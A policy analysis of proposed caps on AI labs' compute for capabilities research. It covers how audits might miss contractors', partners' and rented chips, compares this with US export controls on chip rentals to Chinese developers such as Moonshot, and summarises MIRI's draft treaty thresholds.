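The company then converts its chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and its choice of conversion ratio can change the reported share. If D does all its research on Google's TPUv7s and everything else on H100s, its 105,000 H100-equivalents of research run on about 45,700 TPUv7s at Epoch AI's ratio of 2.3 H100s per TPUv7. A ratio of 1.8 would lower the reported share from 15% to about 12% for the same work. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their ratios, which would let outsiders spot this.

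Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. Work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research even if it also helps safety, and so does any internal inference that supports such work. Idle compute, such as spare machines and racks not yet in use, gets its own category. Larsen and Dean admit they have no precise definition of capabilities work. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute on the permitted side.

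The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to their compute. This is a good way to catch large capabilities projects mislabeled as non-capabilities work. If each pick is independent, a project that uses 10% of the non-capabilities compute has a 96% chance of appearing in a given report. A project that uses 1% has only a 26% chance, but it would almost certainly appear at least once in a year of reports. But the company draws the sample from its own log, so a project on a contractor's cluster would never appear.

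Finally, a third party audits the report. According to Lifland, auditors must check both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using other compute elsewhere. The first check mostly requires good access to the company's records, but those records may not show any compute used elsewhere.

### What the 15% cap is supposed to achieve

Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with two example disclosures, one for a company that is not holding back and one for the same company after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

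| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | About 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities share, which is the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66% to 20%. A 15% cap would be stricter than the second example. If D started at 66%, D would have to cut its capabilities research from 462,000 H100-equivalents to 105,000.

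The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean estimate for their proposal would presumably be shorter if a company met the cap on paper while contractors continued its research. They think that even a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to set up something more durable. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail, including the estimated delay.

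Larsen and Dean think their basic audit method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error near 6% even then. If that means 6% of D's total compute, the error is 42,000 H100-equivalents, so D could report using 105,000 for research while using 147,000. If it means 6% of the reported research compute, the error is only 6,300. Under either reading, leaving out the 100,000 chips that D's contractors use would create a larger error than the audit is supposed to allow.

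### Minimum shares instead of a cap

The August design from AI Futures Project would limit capabilities research indirectly, by setting minimums for other uses. The group suggested that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to external inference and at least 25% to openly published safety work. For D's 700,000 H100-equivalents, these minimums are 490,000 and 175,000. That leaves 35,000, or 5%, for everything else, so capabilities research could get at most a third of what a 15% cap allows. The group also described a simpler stopgap in which companies temporarily use all their compute for external inference.

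The August rule's 5% would also have to cover idle machines. In Larsen and Dean's examples, 7% of compute is idle, so a company like the ones they describe would break the rule even if it did no capabilities research. A workable version would have to leave idle chips out of the total.

Under the August design, auditors check whether the company has published a project's code and outputs, with limited exceptions. An advantage of this is that they don't need to decide whether the project is safety or capabilities work. A company has less reason to use this compute for capabilities research if its competitors will see the results, and outsiders can notice blatant violations. The government would measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the minimums as needed.

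Companies probably could not quickly fill the 25% with useful safety work. The earlier figures for Anthropic suggest that safety work used about 4% of its total compute (6% of the roughly two-thirds that goes to research and development). Anthropic would have to expand that work about sixfold and publish it. A company behind its competitors might also be willing to publish capabilities research, since it has less of an advantage to give away.

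Minimum shares have the same coverage problem as a cap. If D may count the cloud partner's 150,000 serving chips, its total rises to 850,000 chips and the unrestricted 5% grows from 35,000 to 42,500. The partner's chips also count toward the required external inference, so D can use 150,000 fewer of its own chips to meet that requirement. Research on the contractors' 100,000 chips is not counted unless the rule covers work done on D's behalf.

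### Which compute is in scope?

Larsen and Dean want the database to account for all the compute "that the company uses", but elsewhere they describe logging all workloads "running inside the AI company". The two phrases give the same result for rented chips. But a contractor's cluster is not inside the company, though one could say that the company uses it by placing an order. The first phrase is close to the earlier on-behalf test, and the second to the control test.

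Larsen and Dean recognise the gap. Their list of ways to defeat a disclosure includes using external compute (attack 5) and misclassifying capabilities work (attack 7). These are among the attacks that worry them most, partly because they can happen without anyone deciding to deceive. A research team that has used up its chips may buy a finished dataset instead of generating one because the budget allows it. Another team may describe a project by its safety benefits when applying for compute. They recommend that each report state that the company is doing neither.

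This recommendation is useful because the executives who approve the statement must ask their staff whether it is true. But a literal promise to do no capabilities work outside the company would be false for any developer that buys training material. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing sell developers reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and gets graded. A vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write the grading rules. ChinaTalk attributes Claude Opus 5.5's improvement over Opus 5 to this stage of training, which follows pre-training, rather than to a new pre-training run.

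It's not clear how much compute these vendors use. Much of what they sell is software, expert judgement and purchased code, and the developer itself runs the training inside the environment. The 100,000 chips in D's example may therefore be high for such a vendor, though not for a contractor that generates data with large models. A cap on compute would do little to limit the human part of this work, which can raise capabilities with few chips.

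D could honestly make only a narrower statement, such as a list of the suppliers that do capabilities work for it and the chip-hours each one used. The auditor could then check those numbers, and D would add the chip-hours to its own research compute.

### How outside compute distorts the fraction

Let *R* be the capabilities research that D reports and *T* its reported total. If contractors do a further amount *r* of research on chips that D leaves out of both figures, the true share is

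$$\frac{R + r}{T + r}$$

D reports using 105,000 out of 700,000 chips for research, exactly 15%. D's contractors generate and grade training data, which counts as capabilities work under Larsen and Dean's definition. Including their 100,000 chips, D's research uses 205,000 out of 800,000, or about 26%. Leaving out the contractors removes 100,000 chips from both the research count and the total, but the research count is much smaller, so the share falls sharply.

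The cloud partner's chips cause the opposite error, because D can't switch them to research. If D may still count these 150,000 chips in its total, its research limit rises by 22,500 H100-equivalents, from 105,000 to 127,500 (15% of 850,000), even if it buys no chips and serves no more customers.

The table compares five ways to write a 15% cap, assuming the contractors keep using 100,000 chips for D's research. Its last column shows the chips used for all research for D as a share of the 800,000 chips that D and its contractors use.

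| Research counted | Total counted | Research allowed on D's own and rented chips | All research done for D | Share of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's only | 700,000 (controlled) | 105,000 | 205,000 | 26% |
| D's only | 850,000 (controlled and partner's) | 127,500 | 227,500 | 28% |
| D's and contractors' | 800,000 (controlled and contractors') | 20,000 | 120,000 | 15% |
| D's and contractors' | 950,000 (controlled, contractors' and partner's) | 42,500 | 142,500 | 18% |
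| D's and contractors' | 700,000 (controlled) | 5,000 | 105,000 | 13% |

The second row has both errors. D reports 15%, but the research done for it is more than twice what the strictest version allows. That version, in the last row, counts contractors' research but excludes their chips from the total, so hiring a larger contractor doesn't raise D's allowance. The third row treats contractors as part of D. The resulting share is easier to defend as accurate, but D's allowance would rise if a contractor also did non-capabilities work for D.

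As described earlier, Anthropic's and OpenAI's cloud contracts differ in who pays for the partner's chips. If the cap counted chips according to who pays for them, two developers with identical research and customers could get different allowances. A better test would be whether the developer could switch the chips to research. Under that test, the partner's 150,000 chips stay out of D's total whoever pays for them.

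A fixed limit on research compute would avoid the problem with the total. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total compute for research and development. If D's limit were 105,000 H100-equivalents, neither the partner's chips nor growth in D's own fleet would change it. Under a percentage cap, growth in D's fleet raises the allowance. Contractors' research could still go uncounted. A fixed number would also treat companies of different sizes very differently. The same limit would let a start-up with 100,000 chips use all of them for research, while D would have to use 85% of its fleet for other things.

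### When customer traffic becomes research

Some customer traffic later helps to train models, which complicates leaving it out of a research limit, even though serving customers looks like the easiest category to exclude. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord distinguishes inference for outside users from inference that is part of a training programme inside the lab, and argues that the consequences for governance depend on which grows. The same operation can serve both purposes if a developer answers a customer's question and then trains on the answer.

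Larsen and Dean use the training field in the log to handle this. If the company trains on an answer, or on a paraphrase of it, the compute that produced the answer moves into the capabilities share. In their first example, this applies to 2% of all compute. For D, that would be 14,000 H100-equivalents, or more than an eighth of its research allowance under a 15% cap.

Traffic on a partner's machines complicates the count. Suppose the cloud partner sends D the transcripts of a tenth of its traffic and D trains on them. Then 15,000 of the partner's 150,000 chips have in effect generated training data for D and belong in the research count, while the rest still only serve customers. D may not know how many chips produced the transcripts, but the partner could estimate this from its token counts.

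Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. For these customers, Larsen and Dean's log has no transcript, but it still includes the account, model, chip type, time and number of tokens, so an auditor can measure the traffic.

This creates a way to disguise research on D's own chips. A contractor could open such an account, use D's model to write thousands of programming problems, and sell them to D. The log would record the work as use by a paying customer. If the work used 20,000 H100-equivalents, D's true research share would rise from 15% to about 18%. An auditor could compare D's list of customers with its list of suppliers and treat traffic from any company on both lists as research unless that company shows otherwise. The contractor could avoid this check by buying access through the cloud partner,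 whose customer list D may not have.

Lifland points out that a developer could also use another company's public model for its own research. For example, D might pay a competitor for 50,000 H100-equivalents of inference and use the competitor's model to write and test its training code. The competitor would report that it served a customer, and D would report nothing because the inference didn't run on its own chips. Even with both companies under a cap and reporting accurately, neither report would show the 50,000 chips' worth of capabilities research. To close this gap, D would have to count the inference it buys for research, much as Casper and his co-authors would have developers count purchases towards a model's training total.

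### Comparing bills with logs

A developer's log is self-reported, but when the developer rents compute, the provider also keeps a record because it has to know how many chips to charge for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for common standards for compute accounting and notes that many large companies already log and label their compute use by project. Large cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer tools for tracking it. An audit could therefore start from records that companies already keep for business reasons.

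The basic check is simple arithmetic. After converting all chips to the same unit, the auditor would expect

$$\text{billed chip-hours} = \text{logged work} + \text{logged idle time} + \text{unexplained hours}$$

D rents 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 168 million chip-hours over two weeks. Suppose its log shows 156 million hours of work and 9 million hours of idle time. The remaining 3 million hours are less than 2% of the hours D rented, but they equal about 8,900 chips running for the full two weeks. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 8.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly enough to reach the EU's training threshold. Some of the missing hours may have an innocent explanation, such as machines that D was paying for before they worked. The auditor would want an explanation for each large block of missing hours, and might ask the provider when and where those chips were running.

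Bills are much better evidence of total compute than of research compute. The provider knows that D had 500,000 chips for two weeks, but generally not whether D used them to train a model or answer customers. A match between the two records therefore supports the fraction's denominator, total compute. For the numerator, research compute, the auditor still depends on D's labels, code and transcripts.

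D also owns 200,000 chips, which have no rental bill. An auditor could compare the log with purchase invoices and the data centre's electricity use. This is less precise, because power use varies with the type of work, but a hall of chips that the log lists as idle should not be drawing nearly full power.

The chips that D's contractors use don't appear on D's own bills. D's accounts show only that it paid a supplier for a dataset, so the auditor would have to start from the payment. For each large supplier, D could provide the order, and the supplier could report the chip-hours it used to fill it, with its cloud bill as evidence. A supplier with several clients would have to divide its hours among them. Chinese developers buy from some of the American vendors that ChinaTalk describes, so one environment may help several competing companies. If five developers buy the same environment, the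 rule has to specify whether each counts all the compute used to make it or a fifth.

The auditor would need to see records that these companies normally keep from one another. Some cloud providers compete with their own customers, and a data vendor may not want D to learn what it sells to others. An independent auditor could compare the records and tell each company only whether its own figures agree with the others'. D would need to get the supplier's consent when it signs the contract, because afterwards the supplier has little reason to share its records.

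### Objections to the cap

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally than cap their research compute. In response, Lifland and Dean (2026) conclude in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that compute caps are about as good as such restrictions or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a restriction on models has longer-term benefits. They say they may change their minds, and they would support either policy alone if it proved much more feasible. Outside compute is another reason to combine the two, because D may not know how many chips a contractor uses but can refuse to give the contractor its newest model.

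Other critics object to a cap that applies at all times. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Once research passed a threshold, and not before, companies would get incentives to move compute and staff to serving users, building applications or making further automation safer. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the costs. They want any intervention to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody could misuse. A 15% cap on all capabilities research doesn't fit the first condition well, because it also limits work on making models better at routine tasks.

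Lifland answers that a conditional rule needs the same audits, because somebody has to verify that a company past the threshold has stopped the restricted research everywhere. This is a good reason to build the disclosure system early, but it doesn't support any particular percentage for the cap, and Lifland also uses 10% as an example.

Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's August proposal doubted that the US could impose it in time. One estimated that a new law and the rules to enforce it would take four to six years, and argued that existing emergency powers were a poor fit. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Larsen and Dean's plan partly avoids this dispute because companies can begin publishing disclosures without a new law. Larsen and Dean suggest that a company first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires,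 and later in its financial reports, where false statements could have more serious consequences.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if companies agree with one another to adopt a cap, US antitrust law could treat this as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A company that adopts a cap alone should face less antitrust risk, although it may lose ground to competitors without one. Larsen and Dean hope that credible disclosures will encourage those competitors to adopt caps too.

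Limits on American companies could also help Chinese companies catch up. The AI Futures Project expects the limits to slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US so closely. It concludes that the US would lose part of its lead by limiting compute, but probably not all of it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that, under a related AI Futures Project plan, chips accumulated during a slowdown could make progress much faster if the agreement collapsed.

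The most important objection for outside compute is that auditors depend on companies for access. One commenter on the August proposal noted that the evaluation group METR has employee-level access at Anthropic only because the company allows it, and that a company could withdraw such access just when an audit began to restrict its training. Another suggested giving AI auditors a legal right of entry like that of bank examiners. Liability for false reports, which Larsen and Dean recommend, would discourage lying but would not by itself stop a company from ending the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that the field needs many more auditors, credible oversight of them and clear liability rules. A legal right to inspect D's offices would let auditors check the 700,000 chips D controls, but they would need the same right at its contractors to check the other 100,000.

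## What happened when US chip controls covered sales but not rentals?

For about three years, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but apparently let them rent the same chips in other countries. Chinese companies adapted by renting. This is the best-documented case of a compute limit that did not cover machines owned by others. In effect, the controls applied an ownership test, under which Developer D's 500,000 rented chips would not count.

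### Why renting seemed legal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later, it also began requiring a licence to export the chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. Sheppard points out that BIS didn't expressly say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company rented from a Malaysian firm.

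Companies had good reason to think that US export controls didn't cover chip rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS advice that providing computing capacity falls outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Commerce Department had considered regulating such services as early as the mid-2000s, but its legal office decided that the department lacked the authority, according to policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

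Chinese companies that wanted to own chips abroad had less success. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. If a local company had bought the same chips and rented them to ByteDance, the exporter would apparently not have needed a licence.

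Demand moved to Southeast Asia. Sheppard notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced US chips, ranking far higher than they do by size of economy. In Thailand, companies sought government investment support for 27 data-centre and cloud projects between 2022 and 2024, worth 290 billion baht, according to the Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*. Another eight projects, worth 183 billion baht, followed in the first five months of 2025. Some of these data centres serve local or Western customers, and smugglers probably sent some of the imported chips on to China, so the figures are only a loose guide to how much compute Chinese companies rented.

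### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a much broader system that would have rationed chips by sorting countries into three tiers. The US and 18 close partners could import chips almost freely, and China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could import none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had national caps on imports (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025).

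BIS measured the caps in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is 15,832. The White House described the cap for a middle-tier country as about 50,000 advanced chips.

Several provisions let countries import more chips. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the national cap. Thirty customers could therefore have imported about as many chips in a year as the cap allowed the whole country. A government could also double its cap by signing an agreement with the US on export controls and technology security.

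The largest allowance was for trusted operators. A company from a middle-tier country could apply to become a National Validated End-User, which required it to tighten its compliance and reconsider its business with embargoed countries. If BIS approved, the company could receive more than six times the compute that the cap allowed its entire country, so the cap mainly limited companies without this status. This may have been sensible for a policy meant to keep chips away from China, because approved operators had agreed to conditions that BIS could check. But the national cap would have been far too low as a forecast of the country's compute.

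The framework also dealt with rentals. According to a summary on JD Supra, one of its licence exceptions required a certificate that covered rented access, and BIS had to receive the certificate before any shipment above 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s) was exported. In Sheppard's view, new controls on the weights of advanced models would also have limited the sale of computing services to China.

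Most of the framework's duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce them, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. In November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the framework, including the small-order exception and the trusted-operator programme. Because nobody ever had to comply, the framework is evidence of how a government might design national caps, but not of how well they work.

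Its suspension left the rules on rentals even less clear. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. A red flag is weaker than a ban, since an exporter can investigate it and then proceed. Some companies wondered whether BIS had also suspended the older licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS guidance confirmed that this requirement still applied.

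Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control access to chips through cloud services. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

### Moonshot and the servers in Thailand

The best-known accusation about rented chips concerns Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused it of training Kimi K3 in Thailand on Nvidia GB300 servers, which BIS does not allow exporters to sell to China. He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable on a large scale and using several methods of access to avoid detection. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless, according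 to the Thai outlet MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026). Some analysts doubted that distillation alone could explain K3, because Fable had been public for only a short time.

Proving one of the two accusations would not prove the other. Even if Moonshot used the Thai servers, that alone would not show that anyone broke the export rules as most companies then understood them. Whether anyone did would also depend on who bought the servers, how much of the data centre Moonshot used, and what the exporter knew.

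Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers had access to such chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB300) in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could only have rented or smuggled these chips, and the analysis can't show which.

Moonshot also signed contracts in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. If each server holds eight chips, as is common, the contracts cover 256 B300s. Three months later, BIS set a threshold that 223 B300s would exceed.

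### The November 2026 rule

Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a foreign data centre will use them to give Chinese companies "a significant volume of computing power". The threshold is 12 million TPP, which Sheppard converts to 758 H100s or 223 B300s. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than six months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for a single model.

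Compute counts towards this threshold if the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Compute rented by a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the control also covers independent customers from other countries if they train models for a Chinese company, help to train them, or supply it with models. BIS has moved from something like the ownership test to a combination of the control and on-behalf tests.

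The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole, and the links can be digital. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, it has 7,000 chips, but on a literal reading none of the ten exceeds the threshold. If it connects the data centres to train one model, they probably count as linked. The company could still use them separately for small experiments or for serving customers. Treaty proposals that exempt small clusters have a similar weakness.

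The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre that served only Thai customers starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, and the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres already providing this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. WilmerHale notes that BIS didn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

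A separate licence requirement covers all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. The exemption doesn't apply to the rule on rentals, so an American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without the country licence but needs a licence to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer there.

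The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the US. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips that stay in Virginia undergo none of these. A Chinese company could therefore move its work from Malaysia to Virginia, where the US government can inspect the machines more easily but currently has no equivalent limit on renting them. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this point.

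BIS also exempts compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. ChinaTalk considers this exemption one of the main ways the rule could fail. The company that runs the two largest data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. To verify that compute qualifies for the exemption, BIS would need records of what the chips were used for as well as who rented them.

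### Did the duty already exist?

BIS also asserts that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. It counts chips as "for" a Chinese company if that company buys them or remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's compute. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. The two tests cover different rentals, as these invented examples of data centres outside the US show.

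| Chips in the data centre (H100s) | Rented to one Chinese company | 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | November 2026 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | Covered | Not covered |
| 10,000 | 700 | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | Not covered | Covered |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Covered | Covered |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past rentals "contestable". The word "for" can mean what BIS says it means, since a data centre may buy chips solely because a Chinese customer has agreed to rent them. But BIS had advised that cloud computing services fell outside its rules, and in May 2025 it described rentals for Chinese developers as a warning sign rather than saying that many of them already needed a licence. A company that relied on those statements has a reasonable defence. Steptoe's *BIS Targets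 Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) warns that BIS's reading could also cast doubt on "bare-metal" rentals, where a customer has whole servers to itself.

### How much compute do Chinese companies rent?

ChinaTalk estimates that overseas rentals supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. They supplied a third of the compute usable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and implies that China had about 3.6 million H100s' worth of such compute in total.

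ChinaTalk got these figures by modelling China's compute supply from all sources. For frontier training, it counted installed compute, including rentals, in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. It also used Epoch AI's tracking of individual data centres. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam that probably have Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

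ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative. In April it estimated that more than a third of all Chinese compute was rented. The lower figure comes from a new model, so the difference doesn't show that Chinese companies now rent less. Outsiders often have to infer who uses a data centre. Three sites in Johor account for roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants, so a mistake about one large tenant could change the result considerably. Smuggled chips and rentals through intermediaries are also hard to count.

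ChinaTalk's model gives a rough estimate that for every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops, China's frontier compute falls a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. If the rule stopped half of the rentals, the added delay would be five or six months. The quality of Chinese models would not necessarily fall behind by as much, since developers can partly make up for missing chips with distillation. Uncertainty about how much rented compute the rule will stop accounts for about half of the spread in the model's results.

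Some rentals ended quickly. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern and before BIS published the rule. Moonshot then abandoned a $150 million deal for B300 chips in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Indonesia is one of the five countries where most buyers now need a licence for any advanced chips, so the rental rule may not have been the only reason Moonshot abandoned the deal.

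Two cancelled deals are weak evidence about the data centres already operating in Johor. The rule depends on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which may not be enthusiastic. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

### Know-your-customer checks

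Enforcing a limit on rentals requires knowing who the customers are. BIS uses know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies who its clients are and who owns them. A chip exporter must now obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether any customers have Chinese owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter resolves the problem before shipping.

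The government had already applied a narrower version to certain chip exports. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) required applicants to show that the recipient would screen out unauthorised remote users, and to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

These checks intrude on customers who have nothing to do with China. The threshold of 758 H100s determines who needs a licence, but a data centre can't tell whether it has passed that number without checking its smaller customers too. It also has to ask customers what their work is for, because an independent firm may be training a model for a Chinese company. A drug developer might reasonably object if details of its research could pass from the data centre to a chip seller and then to a foreign government.

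Providers' billing records partly address this objection, because they show how many chip-hours each customer rented without revealing the customer's code or data. They are less useful for exemptions based on use, such as the one for recommender systems. An exemption that didn't depend on use would require less surveillance, but it might let through more of the compute the rule is meant to stop.

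In the US, routine reporting could also raise objections under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that bank customers had no protected privacy interest in records kept by their bank. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it ruled that hotels must have a chance to object before they hand their guest registers to the police, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it generally required a warrant for location histories held by phone companies. A cloud customer's name and total bill resemble ordinary business records, but a detailed log of the customer's experiments reveals more, so the objection to collecting it without a warrant would be stronger.

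This objection is fairly weak against the November rule, because most of the data centres and customers are foreign companies outside the US. It would matter more for a cap on American developers. A law could address much of the objection by limiting routine reports to names, owners and chip-hours, and by letting a provider go to court before giving officials anything more detailed.

A more immediate legal problem is whether BIS had the power to issue the rule. WilmerHale observes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It can also argue that it is regulating what happens to exported hardware, which is why the rule treats a new use of a chip as a transfer. That argument is stronger for a data centre that buys chips for a Chinese customer than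 for one that changes customers years later.

### How similar is a cap on a developer?

Chinese companies had a strong reason to rent the chips, because they could not legally buy them. A developer under a cap on owned chips would have a similar reason and would find renting easier. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their compute, whereas Chinese developers had to wait for new data centres in Malaysia.

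The export controls may still have had some effect even though rentals grew. The August contracts valued each of Moonshot's servers at 13.5 million yuan, roughly 350% above the going rate in the US. Moonshot had also agreed to pay about half the price of its Indonesian deal upfront, when 15% is typical. Scarcity probably explains part of these terms, which left Moonshot with less money for more chips. A cap that doesn't cover rentals could likewise slow a developer down a little by making its compute more expensive, but it would have much less effect on a developer that can rent at ordinary prices.

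A government has more direct power over a domestic developer than the US has over Moonshot. BIS can't audit Moonshot's offices in Beijing, so it must work through chip sellers and data centres. A domestic regulator could require D to list every machine it rents and every contractor it pays, and could fine D for omissions. But BIS can threaten to withhold future chips from a data centre that breaks the rules. A company that limits itself voluntarily faces no comparable threat unless a law or contract creates one.

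Export controls are a poor guide to allocation caps. Apart from the recommender exemption, BIS doesn't need to know whether a Chinese company uses its chips for research or for serving customers, but a 15% cap on capabilities research depends on that distinction. If BIS publishes how it verifies the recommender exemption, other regulators could learn something about sorting workloads. However, AI research is much easier to distinguish from recommending videos than from answering a customer's programming questions.

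Closing a gap late also can't undo what happened while it was open. BIS took three years to write an explicit rule on rentals, and by then Moonshot had finished Kimi K3 and published its weights.

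## How can an international limit deal with small clusters, consumer chips and hidden chips?

The US rule on rentals applies only above 758 H100s, and an international treaty would need a minimum size too. Almost any modern computer can train a small AI model, so a treaty covering all compute would have to cover offices, universities and homes. Inspectors could never check them all, and most of what they checked would be harmless. Below the minimum size, the treaty would have to rely on people obeying the law.

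Somebody could still cheat by spreading forbidden work over many clusters or consumer devices that each stay below the minimum, or by keeping a large cluster secret. The strictest detailed proposal exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. A single cluster of that size would need years to break the main training limit, but it is big enough for a good deal of research and far smaller than anything inspectors can reliably find.

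### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a complete treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the treaty, the US and China would lead a coalition to halt this development, possibly for decades. The drafters concede that the political will doesn't exist yet, and they call their numbers best guesses.

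The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, which the drafters considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, provide the training code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. A technical body could make exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

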